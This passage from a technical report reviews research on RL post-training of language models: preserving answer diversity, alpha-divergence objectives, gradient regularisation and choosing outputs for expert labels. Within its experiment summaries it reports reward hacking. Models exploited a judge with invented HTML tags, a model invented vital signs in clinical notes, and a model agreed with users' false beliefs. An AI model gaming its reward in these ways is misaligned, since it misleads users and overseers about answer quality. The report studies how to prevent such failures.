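The algorithm estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. Suppose 16 attempts at the 1-or-2 task contain eight 1s, four 2s and four badly formatted answers. The scaled reward is 2 for each 1, 4 for each 2 and 0 for each badly formatted answer, and the mean is 2. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of 0 for each 1, +2 for each 2 and −2 for each badly formatted answer.

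Answers that do not appear in the group still get no reinforcement. With groups of 16, an outcome with a probability of 1% therefore gets, on average, about 15% of the reinforcement that the theory prescribes. The algorithm also sets a minimum on the estimated frequency so that rare outcomes don't cause huge updates, and this lowers the 15% further.

The paper tests the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known, finite set of valid solutions. The recovery rate is the share of those solutions that the trained model finds. FlowRL, the second baseline, also trains the model to match probabilities to rewards.

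| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains, averaged over five seeds, are large but depend on the settings. On causal graphs, groups of four answers gave a recovery rate of only 17.6%. With a floor of 0.2, the rate was 43.9% for groups of 16, 25.6% for groups of 32 and 42.2% for groups of 64. The paper's explanation, a trade-off between bias and variance, does not account for the drop at 32.

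A second test, on designing molecules, is less convincing. On one task the paper reports 1,478 high-scoring molecules with scaling and one with REINVENT, an established method. When GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task of the same name at the same score threshold, it found 5,433. It needed about 1,430 evaluations to find the first 100, well within the scaling paper's limit of 5,000. The two REINVENT runs must have been done under very different conditions.

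The method depends on a program that can recognise when two answers lead to the same outcome, and the method preserves variety only between outcomes. In a grid experiment with two equally rewarded destinations, the model kept visiting both but settled on a few of the routes to each. Making probabilities proportional to reward can also be a poor goal when mediocre answers are plentiful. If one answer earns 1 and a thousand others earn 0.01 each, the best answer gets only about 9% of the probability.

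### Training against several possible rewards

Different users want different answers to the same prompt, which a single score cannot represent. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over reward functions. The model writes n answers to each prompt, and each reward function scores all of them. The objective is the average, over reward functions, of the best score under each function.

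Suppose half of users want answer A, half want B, and each user sees n = 2 samples. A model that always gives A satisfies 50% of users. A model that gives each answer half the time satisfies 75%, because a user is disappointed only if both samples are the answer they don't want. Averaging the scores of the two samples would give 50% for both models. With m equally likely reward functions that each accept a different answer, the unique optimum gives each of those answers a probability of 1/m, for any n of at least 2. With only one reward function, always giving a single answer is still optimal, so the variety depends on having both several reward functions and several samples.

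When the reward functions are not equally likely, n affects the result. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues derive the optimal probabilities, and the table applies their formula to the earlier survey on four policies.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| n = 2 | 73% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| n = 5 | 42% | 26% | 20% | 12% |
| n = 20 | 29% | 25% | 24% | 22% |

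With n = 2 samples, the model gives no share to the least popular policy, and with n = 20, it gives all the policies nearly equal shares. A developer who wants the shares to match the votes would have to tune n.

In one experiment, answers to MATH problems earned a reward only if they were correct and fell within one of four length ranges. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. Training with the new objective produced answers in all four ranges, with the same overall accuracy. As with a diversity bonus, the developers had to specify in advance which differences they wanted.

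Another experiment used the distribution to represent doubt about the reward. Each MATH problem had eight judges, of whom six, three or one had the right answer, and the model was not told which. A two-billion-parameter Gemma model handled this noise better under the new objective than under ordinary training or under two methods that discount answers the judges disagree about. The objective does not identify the correct judge, though. If one judge is right and all eight favour different answers, the optimal model gives the correct answer one time in eight, so its pass@1 is 12.5% and its pass@8 is 66%. This hedging works only if at least one judge is right. The distribution does not represent doubt about an error that all eight share, such as overrating confident-sounding answers.

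### Aiming at the filtered model with a different divergence

Kruszewski and colleagues accept the filtered model as the goal and blame the loss of variety on the reverse KL, which is infinite for any ordinary language model when the filtered model is the target. The forward KL is usually finite because it sums only over outputs that the filtered model can produce. With μ for the trained model's valid share and π_valid for its distribution among valid outputs, it splits into two parts:

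$$\mathrm{KL}(f \,\|\, \pi) = \log\frac{1}{\mu} + \mathrm{KL}(f \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{valid}})$$

The first part penalises wrong answers and the second penalises changes to the odds among the right ones. The penalty for wrong answers is small. A drop from 99% to 90% valid raises the first part by 0.095. If there are ten equally likely valid answers, cutting one of them from 10% to 0.1% adds 0.37 to the second part.

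The α-divergences are a family that runs from the forward KL, as α approaches 0, to the reverse KL, as α approaches 1. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that they split in a similar way:

$$D_\alpha(\pi, f) = \frac{1-\mu^\alpha}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} + \mu^\alpha\, D_\alpha(\pi_{\mathrm{valid}}, f)$$

For α strictly between 0 and 1, the divergence is finite, and the penalty for wrong answers grows without limit as α approaches 1. The toy example has one invalid output and two valid ones, and the filtered model gives each valid output a probability of 50%.

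| Model (valid, invalid, valid) | Forward KL | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 34%, 33% | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 | 34.1 | infinite |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 10.3 | infinite |
| 1%, 10%, 89% | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.78 | 10.6 | infinite |

The forward KL is lowest for the first model, even though a third of its outputs are wrong. At α = 0.99 the second and third models are almost tied, because they are equally accurate and their different spreads hardly matter.

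A wrong answer gets a reward of −1, and a valid answer y gets (f(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, capped at 10. Suppose the filtered model f gives two valid answers 50% each, but the trained model π gives them 90% and 10%. At α = 0, the common answer's reward is −0.44 and the rare one's is +4. At α = 0.999, both rewards are within 0.002 of zero, so training only distinguishes valid answers from wrong ones, as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

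Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step. They trained a seven-billion-parameter prover on about 10,000 problems and sampled 256 proofs for each of 200 test problems. The last column is the exponential of the average entropy over the lemmas the proofs use.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Effective number of lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 63 |
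| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% | 13 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 51 |
| Reward for pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% | 72 |
| Extra credit for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 25 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 48 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 32 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 13 |

With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 11 fewer problems than the starting model, while the one trained with α = 0.25 solved four more. The choice of α clearly affects the trade-off, but the method has only a slight advantage over other ways of keeping variety. Training with α = 0.25 solved three more problems (1.5 points) than GRPO with a strong penalty, and giving extra credit for unlikely proofs did marginally better than α = 0.9. Training with small values of α was unstable without the cap, and all the evidence comes from one base model and one task.

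The results also do not show why the divergence matters. It could change the path of training, or which compromise is best for a model that cannot represent the filtered model exactly. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during a run to distinguish these explanations, but have not tried it.

Minimising the forward KL from the filtered model differs from adding a forward KL penalty towards the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the penalised objective does not have the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, take the second approach with DPH-RL, which uses the forward KL or the related but symmetric Jensen-Shannon divergence to make the model rehearse answers from the initial policy. They report higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO on mathematics and database queries, with Llama and Qwen models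 of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and less forgetting on other tasks. They claim only that the method reduces the fall in pass@k relative to the base model, not that it eliminates it.

Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the reverse KL, but GRPO's usual penalty already has the gradient of a forward KL. The source of the samples may matter more than the direction of the KL. GRPO estimates its penalty from the trained model's answers, so an answer that the model has dropped never appears in the estimate. DPH-RL samples from the initial policy, which still produces that answer.

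### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

None of these changes makes a single faulty reward more accurate. Ackermann and colleagues also leave the reward unchanged, but steer training towards answers that it scores accurately. They argue that if similar answers deserve similar scores, a sharp peak in the proxy reward is probably an error, so training that settles on a flat maximum should exploit fewer errors. Their method, gradient regularisation, subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective. It estimates the extra term by moving the parameters slightly along the gradient and computing the gradient again. This raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers. The proof assumes continuous outputs and a Gaussian policy, so it applies to text only by analogy.

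The experimental support is stronger. The first three columns below give win rates on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, for three sizes of Qwen2.5. The last two give accuracy on GSM8K for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with either a rule or a small language model as judge.

| Regularisation | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | GSM8K, rule | GSM8K, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
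| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, models learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. With a rule-based reward on MATH, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2%, then fell to 14.3%. With gradient regularisation, it reached 16.2%.

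In a related experiment, periodically replacing the reference model with the current model also led training to flatter regions. In theory, i such rounds have the same optimum as a single run at β/i, but in practice the path of training made a large difference. On a summarisation task, resets raised a small model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β did as well.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour a maximum that is flat but wrong, such as an entire style that the grader overrates. The method also does not directly protect against over-concentration. Once a model gives the same answer every time, all its advantages are zero, so the policy gradient and the penalty on it are also zero.

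### Choosing which outputs to label

A developer with a small budget for expert judgements can use them to correct a cheap grader before training begins. Typical outputs of the current model rarely include the unusual ones that the grader overrates and that the model will learn to produce during training. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) therefore proposes choosing which outputs to label by envelope sampling. This gives each output a weight equal to its highest probability under any model that would result from training against a reward function close to the grader's. In practice, the developer trains a model against the uncorrected grader, samples from it, and keeps the rarer outputs more often.

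In a simplified case where K overrated bad outputs have a combined probability of ε, ordinary sampling needs roughly 1/ε times as many labels as the envelope to find them all. But the paper's general guarantee is weak at low β. In this report's notation, its bound on the loss from remaining errors contains a factor of 1/(2β), which is 500 at β = 0.001. The guarantee also assumes that the true reward is close to the grader's, which a developer usually cannot verify.

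Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on model-written notes of conversations between doctors and patients. The grader rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. A stronger model, standing in for a physician, labelled eight notes, and another model rewrote the grader's instructions to fit the labels.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
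|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, although training then added almost nothing to quality. In a second test, a model answered trivia questions from users who had voiced a wrong belief, and the grader rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising against the uncorrected grader raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 ordinary labels the rate was still above 33%, while 256 envelope labels brought it down to 2.1%. The search in this test was easier than it looks, because each of the 58 questions had only two possible answers and a developer could have listed and labelled all 116.

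### When equal probability promotes mistakes

Correcting the reward and spreading the target solve different problems. Suppose a verifier passes 10 correct answers to a prompt and, by mistake, 30 wrong ones. The reference model assigns a probability of 31% to one correct answer, 1% to each of the other nine, and 0.01% to each wrong one. The table shows the target at a very low β for the faulty and repaired verifiers, with and without MARA's correction.

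| Verifier | Target | Wrong answers | Most common correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Ordinary | 0.7% | 77% |
| Faulty | Equal probability | 75% | 2.5% |
| Repaired | Ordinary | 0% | 78% |
| Repaired | Equal probability | 0% | 10% |

Giving equal probability to every answer that passes the faulty verifier removes the concentration on one answer but makes three-quarters of the outputs wrong. The reference odds had kept these wrong answers rare. Inverse probability scaling has the same optimum here, since every answer that passes earns the same reward. Repairing the verifier removes the wrong answers but leaves one correct answer with 78% of the probability.

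A real run might never sample answers this rare, and then it could not promote them. If it did reach the equal-probability target, the mistakes would at least be easy to find, because three out of four samples would contain one, compared with about one in 134 under the ordinary target.
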